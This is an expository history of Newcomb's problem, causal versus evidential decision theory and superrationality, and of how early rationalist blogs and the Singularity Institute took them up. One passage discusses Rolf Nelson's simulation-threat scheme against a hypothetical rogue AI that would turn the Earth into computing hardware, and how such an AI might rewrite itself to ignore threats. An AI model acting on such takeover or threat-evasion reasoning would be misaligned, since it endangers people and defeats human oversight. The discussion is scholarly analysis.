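# Newcomb's problem in the early rationalist community, and how it entered AI alignment research

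## Newcomb's problem and the community that took it up

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose among acts. An agent must choose whether to take one box or two, after a very good predictor has either filled one of the boxes or left it empty, depending on the choice it predicted. Philosophers have argued about the problem in print since 1969. Between 2008 and 2012 it became the best-known puzzle on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs about human reasoning, and their readers built new decision theories to answer it. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman artificial intelligence, adopted those theories in its research.

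The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard version of the problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this. Rationalist bloggers called the predictor Omega.

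William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, stated the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Gregory Benford, who had worked with him, recalled that Newcomb would take only the one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being". The philosopher Robert Nozick heard the puzzle in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at what Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) describes as a cocktail party. Nozick's 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", introduced it to philosophers. Martin Gardner brought it to a wider audience in his July 1973 Scientific American column, which drew so much mail that Nozick agreed to read it and respond. Nozick's comments fill most of Gardner's March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.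 The letter-writers favoured taking one box by about 2.5 to one.

### The two arguments

The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so the money is either in the opaque box or not by the time the player chooses.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

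In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 larger than the top one. Decision theorists say that one act dominates another when it does better whatever the state of the world, and a rule against choosing dominated acts seems about as safe as any rule of rationality could be. Nozick illustrated this by supposing that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been looking into it for a week. In Slate's version, the onlooker is the chooser's wife, and she wants him to take both boxes whatever she sees.

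The case for one box uses expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent chooses. Then:

- One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two payoffs are equal when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and concluded that it settled the problem. Nozick pointed out that their cut-off also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the agent.

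The sums of money affect people's confidence more than either argument allows. Slate reports that by the 1990s Nozick thought both arguments deserved some weight, because even resolute two-boxers will take one box if the clear box holds $1, and nearly all one-boxers will take both if it holds $900,000. Dominance gives no reason for the first switch, and expected value gives none for the second, at least against a 99 percent predictor, because the expected value of one-boxing is still $990,000, compared with $910,000 for two-boxing.

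Both sides agree that one-boxers tend to leave with more money. They disagree about whether those winnings are evidence about what a given agent should do. Some readers told Nozick that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. He replied that this was too simple, because the two-boxer fully expects to end up with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, contains a good argument that the winnings are evidence. A bystander would be right to bet that a one-boxer will do better than a two-boxer, and the agent has the same evidence as the bystander, so the agent has no reason to believe anything different. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoff of people who take one box with the average payoff of people who take two, when the question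 is what each choice would pay a single individual.

Wolpert and Benford trace the disagreement to what each side holds fixed. One-boxers hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, so a different choice means a different prediction. Two-boxers hold the prediction fixed, so a different choice changes only how accurate the predictor is. The two cannot be set independently in the same game, and the usual wording of the puzzle doesn't specify which game the agent is in. This diagnosis seems right, but the agent still has to decide which quantity to hold fixed, which is what the philosophers were arguing about.

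### Causal and evidential decision theory

Out of the two arguments came two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Richard Jeffrey had given the theory its classic form in 1965. Its value for an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given that the agent does A, and u measures how good the outcome is. The calculation with p above is a case of this formula, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

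Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal consequences. It replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to do A. Robert Stalnaker suggested the substitution in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. The agent's act cannot affect a prediction already made, so the probability q that the opaque box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, even if the predictor is perfect, so expected value and dominance no longer conflict.

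A medical case, the smoking lesion, turned many philosophers against EDT, which might otherwise have kept the upper hand because its followers get rich in Newcomb's problem. Susan would enjoy smoking and is deciding whether to smoke. In her world smoking does not cause cancer. A genetic lesion causes both cancer and smoking, which is why smokers get cancer more often. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −100, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does, and that 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of abstainers have the lesion. EDT's formula gives smoking a value of 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining a value of −20, so Susan should abstain. But she either has the lesion or does not, and abstaining cannot change that. She would be giving up a pleasure to receive better news about her genes. CDT's formula puts smoking ahead by 1 whatever the chance of the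 lesion, just as it puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000.

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) identifies examples of this sort as the basis of the case against EDT. The difficulty is also called Solomon's problem, after a version in which King Solomon wants another man's wife but worries that taking her would be a sign of the poor charisma that gets kings overthrown. In Nozick's own example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also makes people inclined towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that would be more favourable evidence about his parentage. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild".

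EDT has a defence, known to philosophers as the tickle defence, which a participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* set out briefly. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by making them want to, and Susan already knows that she wants to. She then already has all the evidence about her genes that smoking could give her, so lighting the cigarette adds no further bad news, and EDT lets her smoke. Nozick had noticed much the same weakness in his own example. The defence depends on the lesion working through desires that the agent can observe, and it is easy to write a story in which it does not.

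Nozick had plainly challenged one-boxers who accept dominance reasoning for the cigarettes to explain why they reject it for the boxes. The agent's act correlates with the lesion in one case and the prediction in the other, but causes neither. One possible difference is the source of the correlation. The lesion gives people a taste for tobacco regardless of how they deliberate, whereas the predictor succeeds by anticipating where the agent's deliberation will end. In the sense that became important on the blogs, a Newcomb-like problem is any decision whose outcome depends on a prediction, copy or simulation of the chooser's own reasoning.

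Such problems can arise without an alien or genie. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people must each choose, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Lewis observed, as did Gibbard and Harper, that if the prisoners are psychological twins who know they think alike, each faces Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Causal decision theorists refuse to cooperate even then, because one twin's choice does not cause the other's.

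Two-boxers also had a reply to the taunt that one-boxers get rich, known among philosophers as "why ain'cha rich?". They hold that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality. A sensible person who saw it coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box and profit from it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the position, one-boxing remains irrational even for someone who was rational to acquire the disposition. This distinction is coherent, but it is awkward for anyone who has to design an agent rather than just evaluate one, because the designer chooses the disposition and the acts follow from it.

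By 2008 CDT was the leading view among decision theorists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose January 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* introduced the puzzle to many of his readers, described two-boxing as the dominant consensus in the field. He opposed that consensus. *Two-boxing is irrational* also opposes it, but concedes that two-boxing seems the only rational option to many, perhaps most, philosophers who have considered the matter. Neither claim was based on a count of philosophers' views. PhilPapers' *Causal Decision Theory* more cautiously calls the theory one of the most prominent accounts of rational choice. CDT also had critics within philosophy, including Egan, whose 2007 paper altered the standard counterexamples to EDT to make them counterexamples to CDT.

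### The blogs and the institute

Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky's post appeared, began in late 2006 as a group blog on systematic errors in human judgement and what people might do about them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was its leading figure, and Yudkowsky became its most prolific contributor. Its readers included programmers, students and some academics, and they were keen on probability theory and thought experiments with a definite answer.

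LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias in early 2009; its introductory page, "About Less Wrong", is dated 23 February. Yudkowsky's essays moved to the new site, where any registered reader could publish posts and vote on those of others. People with no academic position in philosophy could therefore propose a decision theory and have strangers look for flaws in it within days.

Yudkowsky is a self-taught writer and AI researcher with no university degree. In his post he argued for one-boxing because rational agents should win, an argument his readers repeated for years. He gave his field as self-modifying AI, meaning programs that can rewrite their own code, and said he had already worked out a theory that recommends taking one box but wrote too slowly to publish it. He acknowledged that it was harder to find a coherent mathematical theory that recommends one-boxing without giving absurd answers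 to other problems than to find arguments for one-boxing. Nozick had made the same demand, and a theory that told Susan not to smoke would not have met it.

His employer was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had co-founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Donations funded it, and its research staff was very small. Its aim was what the community called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI built to have goals that are good for people. Many of the institute's supporters found it through the two blogs, so the people who argued about Omega in comment threads overlapped heavily with those who funded the institute's research or later did it.

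The puzzle was not an obvious choice for them. Nozick's paper was nearly forty years old when Yudkowsky wrote his post, and most specialists who had studied the problem had settled on an answer he rejected. No one was about to build an AI that would face the situation the puzzle describes. Why did people who feared that superhuman AI might end in disaster spend so much time on it? Did the worry about AI lead them to decision theory, or did they already like the puzzle and find the connection to AI afterwards?

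## Before 2008: self-modifying AI, superrationality and the mailing lists

Yudkowsky defended one-boxing in public almost five years before his blog post. In *Re: Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky (2003) told the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed AI and other radical technologies, that Newcomb's problem was easy to resolve with "a timeless formulation of decision theory". He was answering Hal Finney, who had compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma and believed that game theorists would call the choice with the better payoff irrational in both.

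### Superrationality

The word in his subject line came from Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher who wrote a column for Scientific American in the early 1980s. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983), his May column, introduced readers to the dilemma. In his June column, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he proposed a way out of it and reported how twenty of his friends had played.

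Each friend had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and the one choice counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing. If k of the other nineteen cooperate, then:

- Cooperating pays 3k
- Defecting pays 5k + (19 − k) = 4k + 19

Defecting therefore pays 19 + k dollars more than cooperating, whatever the others do, so the dominance reasoning that recommends taking both boxes also recommends defecting. But everyone gets $19 if all defect and $57 if all cooperate.

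Hofstadter argued that ideal reasoners should cooperate. If the players can reason their way to an answer at all, they will all reach the same one, just as any two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will get 39. That leaves only two outcomes, everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and every player prefers the first. He called players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another's reliance, and so on. Choosing at random doesn't help them in the two-person game. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest when p = 1.

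The standard objection is that the players' choices can be correlated without influencing one another. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends, lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he could not see how his choice would affect anybody else's, so he treated theirs as fixed and defected. Martin Gardner, who said the dilemma was like Newcomb's paradox, also defected. Hofstadter agreed that the players do not influence one another. He asked readers to imagine other people's answers to the division problem in sealed envelopes. Someone who corrects her own answer from 49 to 39 changes nothing in the envelopes, but she changes her mind about what they contain. Likewise, a player who finds the case for defecting compelling should expect the others to defect. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect, as in the psychological twins case.

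Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than the argument. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector. The argument needs players who reason in the same way and know that they do. Even twenty clever friends didn't meet that condition, but two copies of the same computer program, given the same input, meet it exactly.

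A little doubt can also make cooperation break down. In a game that grew out of an argument with Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people get $1,000 each if nobody presses a button. If anyone does, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. If the others act independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff only when each of them has less than about an 11 percent chance of pressing, and each of them is nervously making the same calculation.

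Superrational players may also act differently from one another. Hofstadter imagined offering a billion dollars to twenty people, on condition that exactly one of them claims it. Their best shared plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim the money only if it lands on a chosen number, which gives about a 38 percent chance of a single winner. A player whose die lands on another number seems to have nothing to lose by claiming anyway. Hofstadter replied that a person who would do that had never really decided to abide by the die. Updateless decision theory similarly tells an agent to keep to the best plan after seeing how things turned out, though Wei Dai reached the idea by another route.

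### An AI that rewrites its own code

The Singularity Institute had a reason to think about programs in particular, because its stated mission when it was founded in July 2000 was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. It planned to start with a seed AI, a program able to understand and improve its own source code. Each version would write a better one, until the result far exceeded human intelligence.

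At first the institute wanted this to happen as fast as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By its own later account, it turned to what is now called alignment around 2003, but it did not give up on building the AI itself. In a talk that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it, because someone had to. Bailey (2007) described a milder aim in the press article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, writing that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that any superhuman AI that eventually appeared would be friendly to humans.

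Anyone with such a plan has to ask which decision procedure the program will use after it rewrites itself. Suppose a seed AI follows CDT and learns that Omega will inspect its code tomorrow and then offer it the boxes. If the AI leaves its code alone, Omega will predict two-boxing and the AI will get $1,000. If it rewrites itself today to one-box, Omega will put $1 million in the opaque box. Because the rewrite causes the money to be there, CDT itself recommends it.

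If Omega inspected the code before the rewrite, the rewrite cannot affect what is in the box, so CDT gives no reason to remove the two-boxing. A CDT program would therefore turn itself into a hybrid that takes one box from predictors that examine it after the rewrite and two boxes from those that examined it before. This hybrid would no longer follow CDT, and its builders would have neither designed nor analysed it.

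Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, an undated biographical note, presents a "reflective decision theory" as a foundation for describing agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code. But the note uses the institute's later name, MIRI, so it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2000.

### Wei Dai and the multiverse

Dai, who later proposed updateless decision theory, had been a regular on Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography, and did not start from AI. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) invited Extropians readers to a new list, usually called everything-list, to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist.

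That idea complicates the notion of choice. People normally take the effects of a choice to be the events that would not have happened without it. Dai asked how there could be an alternative in which nobody made the choice if every possible universe exists. In *Re: predictions*, Bostrom (1998) replied by asking why there could not be a different totality of universes in which he made it. A year later, the two were discussing bets. In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Dai (1999) described a bet offered to infinitely many people who cannot tell which of them they are, so that their average winnings might have no definite value.

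Puzzles of this kind belong to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that the reasoner is a certain sort of observer. It requires deciding which observers to count, and nobody had a good rule for that. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, tried to do without such a rule. He described an oracle, a machine with no consciousness that answers questions to maximise something such as social welfare. It searches all possible worlds for instances of itself that face the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would follow if all those instances gave that answer, then gives the answer with the best outcome.

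Dai suggested that people could decide in the same way. Someone betting on a coin toss has indistinguishable counterparts in worlds where the coin landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails. She can ask what would happen if all of them placed the same bet, without asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that she still has to know how much weight the heads worlds carry relative to the tails worlds, and that this weight functions as a probability. He also thought that finding something out and deciding what to do were separate tasks. Dai answered that without a decision theory nothing constrains anthropic reasoning, because one might as well believe anything that doesn't affect one's actions. Mallah was right about the weights, and Dai's later examples include them.

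The oracle chooses for all its instances at once, much as a superrational player does, but Dai did not hold the idea consistently. In April 2002, he asked in *decision theory papers* how many people on everything-list shared his interest in decision theory (Dai, 2002). One of the two papers he recommended there models agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know.

By the middle of that year he had partly changed his mind. Dai (2002) imagined an "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the two players have forgotten which of them they are. Each serves one year in prison if both cooperate and five if both defect, while a lone defector serves three months and the other player ten years. A player who thought of himself as both people would cooperate. Dai found that counterintuitive and went back to ordinary game theory, in which each player takes the other's choice as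 given and defects.

Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, described a computer that prints the millionth binary digit of pi but prints the wrong digit in 1 percent of the branches of the multiverse. Someone who sees a 0 must guess the true digit, with a reward if she is right and a roughly equal punishment if she is wrong. An ordinary reasoner starts by giving 0 a probability of 50 percent. After seeing the printout, she raises it to 99 percent by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence) and guesses 0.

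Dai contrasted her with an "altruist-Platonist", who cares about all her copies and keeps assigning a probability of 50 percent to each digit. If the digit is 0, 99 percent of her copies see a 0, and if it is 1, only 1 percent do. For her, guessing 0 therefore has a 50 percent chance of rewarding 99 percent of her copies and a 50 percent chance of punishing 1 percent of them. If value is proportional to the number of copies, the possible reward outweighs the possible punishment by 99 to 1, as it does for the ordinary reasoner. If she also applied Bayes's rule, she would count the evidence twice and arrive at 9,801 to 1.

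Dai called this a very alien way of reasoning, doubted that humans could practise it in daily life, and wondered which type a Friendly AI would be. The decision theory he proposed in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also does without explicit Bayesian updating. Because the same author used the same device both times, the continuity between the two ideas is hard to doubt. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted on SL4, a list about superhuman AI and the far future, from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009, so he was part of the same conversation throughout.

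### The Golden Law

In 2003, Yudkowsky connected Dai's ideas to Hofstadter's on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. He argued that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal AI, would do badly in situations like the prisoner's dilemma because it cannot reason about itself. He also suspected that superrationality would be far more common among minds more advanced than ours. When Dai pointed out that game theorists did not accept superrationality, Yudkowsky replied that Dai had stated its underlying structure in his own definition of expected utility.

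In the message to Extropians that May, Yudkowsky called his principle the Golden Law. It describes sufficiently similar decision processes as giving identical or correlated outputs wherever they run. Its advice is that an agent should decide as if it controlled the output of the mathematical object that represents its decision system, not just its own body. He credited Dai with a simpler version, in which an agent compares the value of the multiverse given that it chooses A with the value given that it chooses B.

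The two versions can disagree. Dai's, read literally, is a form of EDT, which implies that Susan should not smoke. The Golden Law can permit smoking, since a lesion is not a copy of her decision process. But the message gives no method for identifying which parts of the world count as copies, or for calculating what would follow if a fixed piece of mathematics had a different output. Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary of his theory six years later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is very close to the Golden Law, so the mathematics was most of what he still lacked in 2003.

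Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) claims to formalise superrationality and uses Hofstadter's name for it. AI was already part of the discussion by 2003, in the criticism of AIXI and in Dai's question about a Friendly AI, but most of the ideas came from a magazine column and from speculation about parallel universes. The May message complains that game theorists have the wrong idea of rationality. It does not argue that a Friendly AI project needs a solution to Newcomb's problem.

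### Drescher's book and Nelson's threat

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist with a background in AI, defended one-boxing in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. He treats the mind as a machine in a deterministic universe and asks how choice can make sense for it. He argues that an agent can reasonably act for the sake of something its act does not cause, if the two are connected in the right way, as a choice is with an accurate prediction of it. Yudkowsky cites the book in a footnote, among other alternatives to CDT and EDT, so he knew of it by 2010. The Golden Law cannot have come from the book, because it is three years older. Drescher later took part in the LessWrong discussions and found problems for the new theories.

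In 2007 Rolf Nelson, a contributor to SL4, proposed a way to deter a hostile AI that does not yet exist. Suppose that in 2040 the world gets either a Friendly AI or a rogue one, whose only goal is to calculate some number C to 400 decimal places and which is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson would publicly promise in 2007 that, if the Friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that could have arrived instead, with the same beliefs and observations. He would run the copy until it thought it was about to destroy humanity, then let it finish calculating C if it relented, or switch it off before it finished if it went ahead. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

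Let q be the probability the AI gives to being the original, b its chance of finishing C if it seizes the Earth, and g its chance if it leaves people alone. Seizing the Earth succeeds with probability q × b, and leaving people alone succeeds with probability g. If b is 99 percent and g is 90 percent, the AI should leave people alone once it sees more than about a 9 percent chance that it is the copy. The choice is Newcomb-like because the outcome depends on a simulation of the chooser's reasoning. It also depends heavily on the AI's goal, since a calculation is as good inside a simulation as outside, while an AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing inside a simulation.

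Nelson thought the scheme was unlikely to succeed, but not so unlikely that the idea was worthless. In a December 2007 post on his own blog, on the same page as *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or its programmers might have given it an axiom that it was not in one. An AI that used something like EDT might create a large number of simulated copies of itself.

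Later that month Nelson noted a parallel in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he was not entirely comfortable with this. Nelson had made his own proposal independently, before a comment led him to the paper.

His proposal reached later writers on AI, and *Message to Any Future AI* discusses it as "Rolf Nelson's attack". On LessWrong, one commenter objected that a rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore all such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then find only the rewritten program, so the threat would be pointless. Another reader replied that the AI would have no reason to rewrite itself if it expected to be punished regardless.

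## January 2008 to April 2009: the argument that rational agents should win

On 31 January 2008 Yudkowsky took Newcomb's problem from the mailing lists to Overcoming Bias. His post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, gives his reasons for wanting a new theory, most of which concern what it means to call a choice rational. It does not give a method for calculating what an agent should do. In his version, Omega has played the game 100 times and been right every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of another success after a run of them, puts the chance that Omega will be right again at 101/102, or about 99 percent.

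### Winning as the test

Yudkowsky's main claim was that rational agents should win. Winning means getting what one wants, whatever that is, so someone who cares about other people wins by making them happy. He thought people should drop any rule of reasoning, even Bayes's rule, if following it predictably leaves them worse off by that standard. But he thought they should not change their goals to save the rule, as a two-boxer would by deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000.

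Yudkowsky wanted to start with the agents who leave with the most money, develop a theory of which agents those are, and work out from it what is reasonable. This reverses a common order of argument, in which one first settles what is reasonable and then asks whether reasonable people get rich.

The argument works well against people who think that taking both boxes is rational and that rational choices sometimes lose. They need to explain why anyone should want to be rational in that sense. But many causal decision theorists hold that the two-boxer is winning, because she gets $1,000 more than she would have by leaving the clear box behind. They agree that rational agents should win, but they measure winning differently. Yudkowsky compares agents who choose differently, while they compare the acts open to a single agent after Omega has left. William Bamberger had urged Gardner to make the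 same comparison.

Yudkowsky warned readers to be suspicious of any definition of winning that excludes the person sitting on the heap of money. The advice is sensible, but here it assumes that his comparison is the right one. Clifton, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author later argued that appealing to winning cannot settle which decision theory to adopt.

Yudkowsky also asked whether a two-boxer would want someone to change her mind. If an extra hour's thought would convince her that one-boxing is rational, she would take one box and find it full. He thought it strange to want to be convinced by an argument because of its effects, when reasoning is normally meant to find out which choice is best. A causal decision theorist can answer that the hour's value depends on whether it comes before Omega makes its prediction. If it does, turning her into a one-boxer causes the box to be full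 and is worth nearly a million dollars. After the prediction, changing her mind has no effect on what is in the box and costs her $1,000.

He then raised the stakes by supposing that an asteroid is heading for Earth, that the clear box contains a deflector that works 10 percent of the time, and that the opaque box may contain one that always works. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing saves the Earth 99 percent of the time and two-boxing about 11 percent. Few people would want to rely on the dominance argument then. But the argument also becomes more urgent, because if the opaque box is empty, a one-boxer has thrown away the only chance of saving the Earth. One-boxing also requires a slightly better predictor than before, since the break-even accuracy rises from 50.05 percent to 52.6 percent. One reader said that he would be more likely to take both boxes if the world depended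 on it, because he would no longer want to gamble on Omega's powers being real.

### What Omega rewards

Two-boxers often say that one-boxers get rich because Omega rewards irrational dispositions. Yudkowsky agreed that a powerful being could do this. It could pay people who carry a particular gene, whatever they choose. It could also pay only people who choose by listing their options in English and taking the last in alphabetical order, and give nothing to those who make the same choice another way. But Omega fills the box for anyone it expects to take only one box, regardless of the reasoning behind the choice.

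The obvious reply is that Omega acts before the choice. An agent who looked like a confirmed two-boxer when Omega examined him, and who then took one box on a whim, would get nothing. Strictly speaking, the reward depends on what the agent was like when Omega examined him, and he can no longer change that when he chooses. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he wrote that Omega cares about the *predicted* decision. Such cases are rare if the predictor is good, but their rarity does not show that the choice controls the contents of the box.

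Part of his argument survives. Omega does not penalize causal decision theory (CDT) itself, and would pay a follower of CDT who somehow predictably took one box the same as any other one-boxer. The two-boxer can therefore complain only that the game is rigged against the choice her reasoning leads her to make, which is a much weaker complaint than saying it is rigged against the reasoning itself.

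A reader later invented an Omega to which the original complaint would apply, one that fills the box if and only if the player is irrational. If rationality means whatever wins, this rule contradicts itself, much like Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. The community usually set such cases aside. In the discussion of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an August 2010 post, a commenter responded to the philosopher Richard Chappell's examples of agents that suffer for how they think, whatever they do. The commenter said that the decision theories LessWrong was by then developing were meant for situations in which outcomes depend only on what an agent would do. This restricts the slogan, since rational agents should then win only in games whose outcomes don't depend on their reasons for acting.

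### Rachel and Irene

The most careful defence of two-boxing in the post is a long quotation from *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, by the philosopher James Joyce. In his version, a psychologist plays the predictor and puts $1,000,000 in the account of anyone he expects to refuse an extra $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and gets the $1,000,000, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more.

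Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She knew this, so she had good reason to think that the million was not in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because she would have been better off as the refusing type, but that she is only wishing for Irene's options. With a million already in the account, Rachel would still take the $1,000 and leave with $1,001,000. She thinks Irene also made a mistake, even though Irene became rich.

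Yudkowsky replied that one should never envy another person's mere choice, a principle he counted as part of what rationality means. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist paid for genes. But the psychologist pays for a choice that anyone can make, so Rachel could simply make the choice she envies.

Joyce's answer holds up better than Yudkowsky allowed. The psychologist has already made the prediction and Rachel's account is empty, so she would get nothing by doing the act she envies. She envies that act together with a full account, and the two sides disagree about whether the account is part of her circumstances or follows from her choice. Yudkowsky's principle assumes that it follows from her choice, so people will find the principle compelling if they already hold the predictor's accuracy fixed, but have no reason to accept it if they hold the prediction fixed.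 Yudkowsky said that he had not given a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory, and that doing so would take a book or a doctoral thesis.

Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky had answered on the Extropians list in 2003, wrote under the post that he had favoured one box until he read Joyce's book. He asked the one-boxers whether they believed the contents of the box were already fixed, and whether anything they did now could change them. Almost three years later someone replied that the contents were fixed and that he could not change them, then asked how much money he would get with each choice, and took one box.

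### The program that rewrites itself

The argument from AI takes up only a few paragraphs of the post. Like the seed AI that follows CDT, a two-boxing program that foresaw Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box, with almost no effort. If it expected Newcomb-like problems without knowing their exact form, it would need to become an agent that does well in all of them. Yudkowsky said that one could specify such an agent formally.

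Robin Hanson objected in the comments that this was an ordinary case of time inconsistency, in which people want to commit to something they will later want to get out of. For example, people want others to know that they will punish anyone who hurts them, but once the harm is done, punishing the offender only leaves them worse off. Hanson wrote that game theorists know the problem well and attribute it to the game rather than to the player's analysis of it. He suggested that since most game theorists and decision theorists disagreed with Yudkowsky, perhaps they were right.

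Yudkowsky answered, "remember I have to build a damn AI out of this theory". He argued that an AI that expects to disagree with its future self will try to change that, and he did not think a self-modifying AI would keep using the standard theory for more than 50 milliseconds. A theory that gives different advice at different times seemed to him no better than arithmetic in which 2 + 2 is 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis. He added that a CDT program that rewrote itself would not remove the conflict between its earlier and later selves, but only let one of them win.

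Another exchange in the comments used a timeline to illustrate the disagreement. Omega fills the boxes at 7:05. At 7:00 a causal decision theorist wants to be someone who takes one box, but at 7:06 she wants to take both. Omega foresees that she will change her mind and leaves the opaque box empty, so resolving at 7:00 to take one box doesn't help unless she can keep that resolution.

This argument withstands criticism better than the post's others, though its conclusion is narrower than the slogan. It shows that CDT is not reflectively stable, because an agent that follows CDT and is free to rewrite its own code would replace it. Rachel can accept this because she already separates the best disposition from the best act, but a programmer still has to decide what the code will do at 7:06.

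The exchange also bears on why this community took up the puzzle. Yudkowsky's 2003 message to Extropians did not mention any need to build something. By January 2008, he was citing the needs of a self-modifying AI in answer to academic opinion. He may have had that reason all along, but his preference for one box came first in the public record.

### A theory that readers could not see

Yudkowsky said he had a theory but had shelved it, because the write-up had turned into a small book and he had a more important one to write. He wrote that his margin was too small to contain it, echoing Fermat's excuse for leaving out a proof. He said he would return to the theory if a university would accept it as a doctoral thesis.

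Readers therefore had a conclusion to argue about but had to supply the theory themselves. One proposed a game of twenty questions to get it out of him. The reader's first guess was that EDT might go wrong only when the agent leaves out some of the evidence, such as the fact that it is using EDT. The same reader soon thought of a counterexample, in which a virus first makes people use EDT and later kills them, so EDT would advise against using EDT.

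Others looked for ways to beat Omega. One planned to take only the opaque box with a probability of 51 percent, using a quantum random number generator whose output no predictor could foresee. Omega would have to predict one-boxing as the more likely choice, and the expected payoff would be $1,000,490. A commenter replied that the usual rules have Omega treat anyone who randomises as a two-boxer. Another reader proposed opening the opaque box first and taking the $1,000 only if that box was empty. Either prediction would then come true, so the rules would no longer determine which one Omega should make. The opposite plan, taking the $1,000 only if the opaque box was full, would make either prediction false, so the puzzle works only if the player decides before looking.

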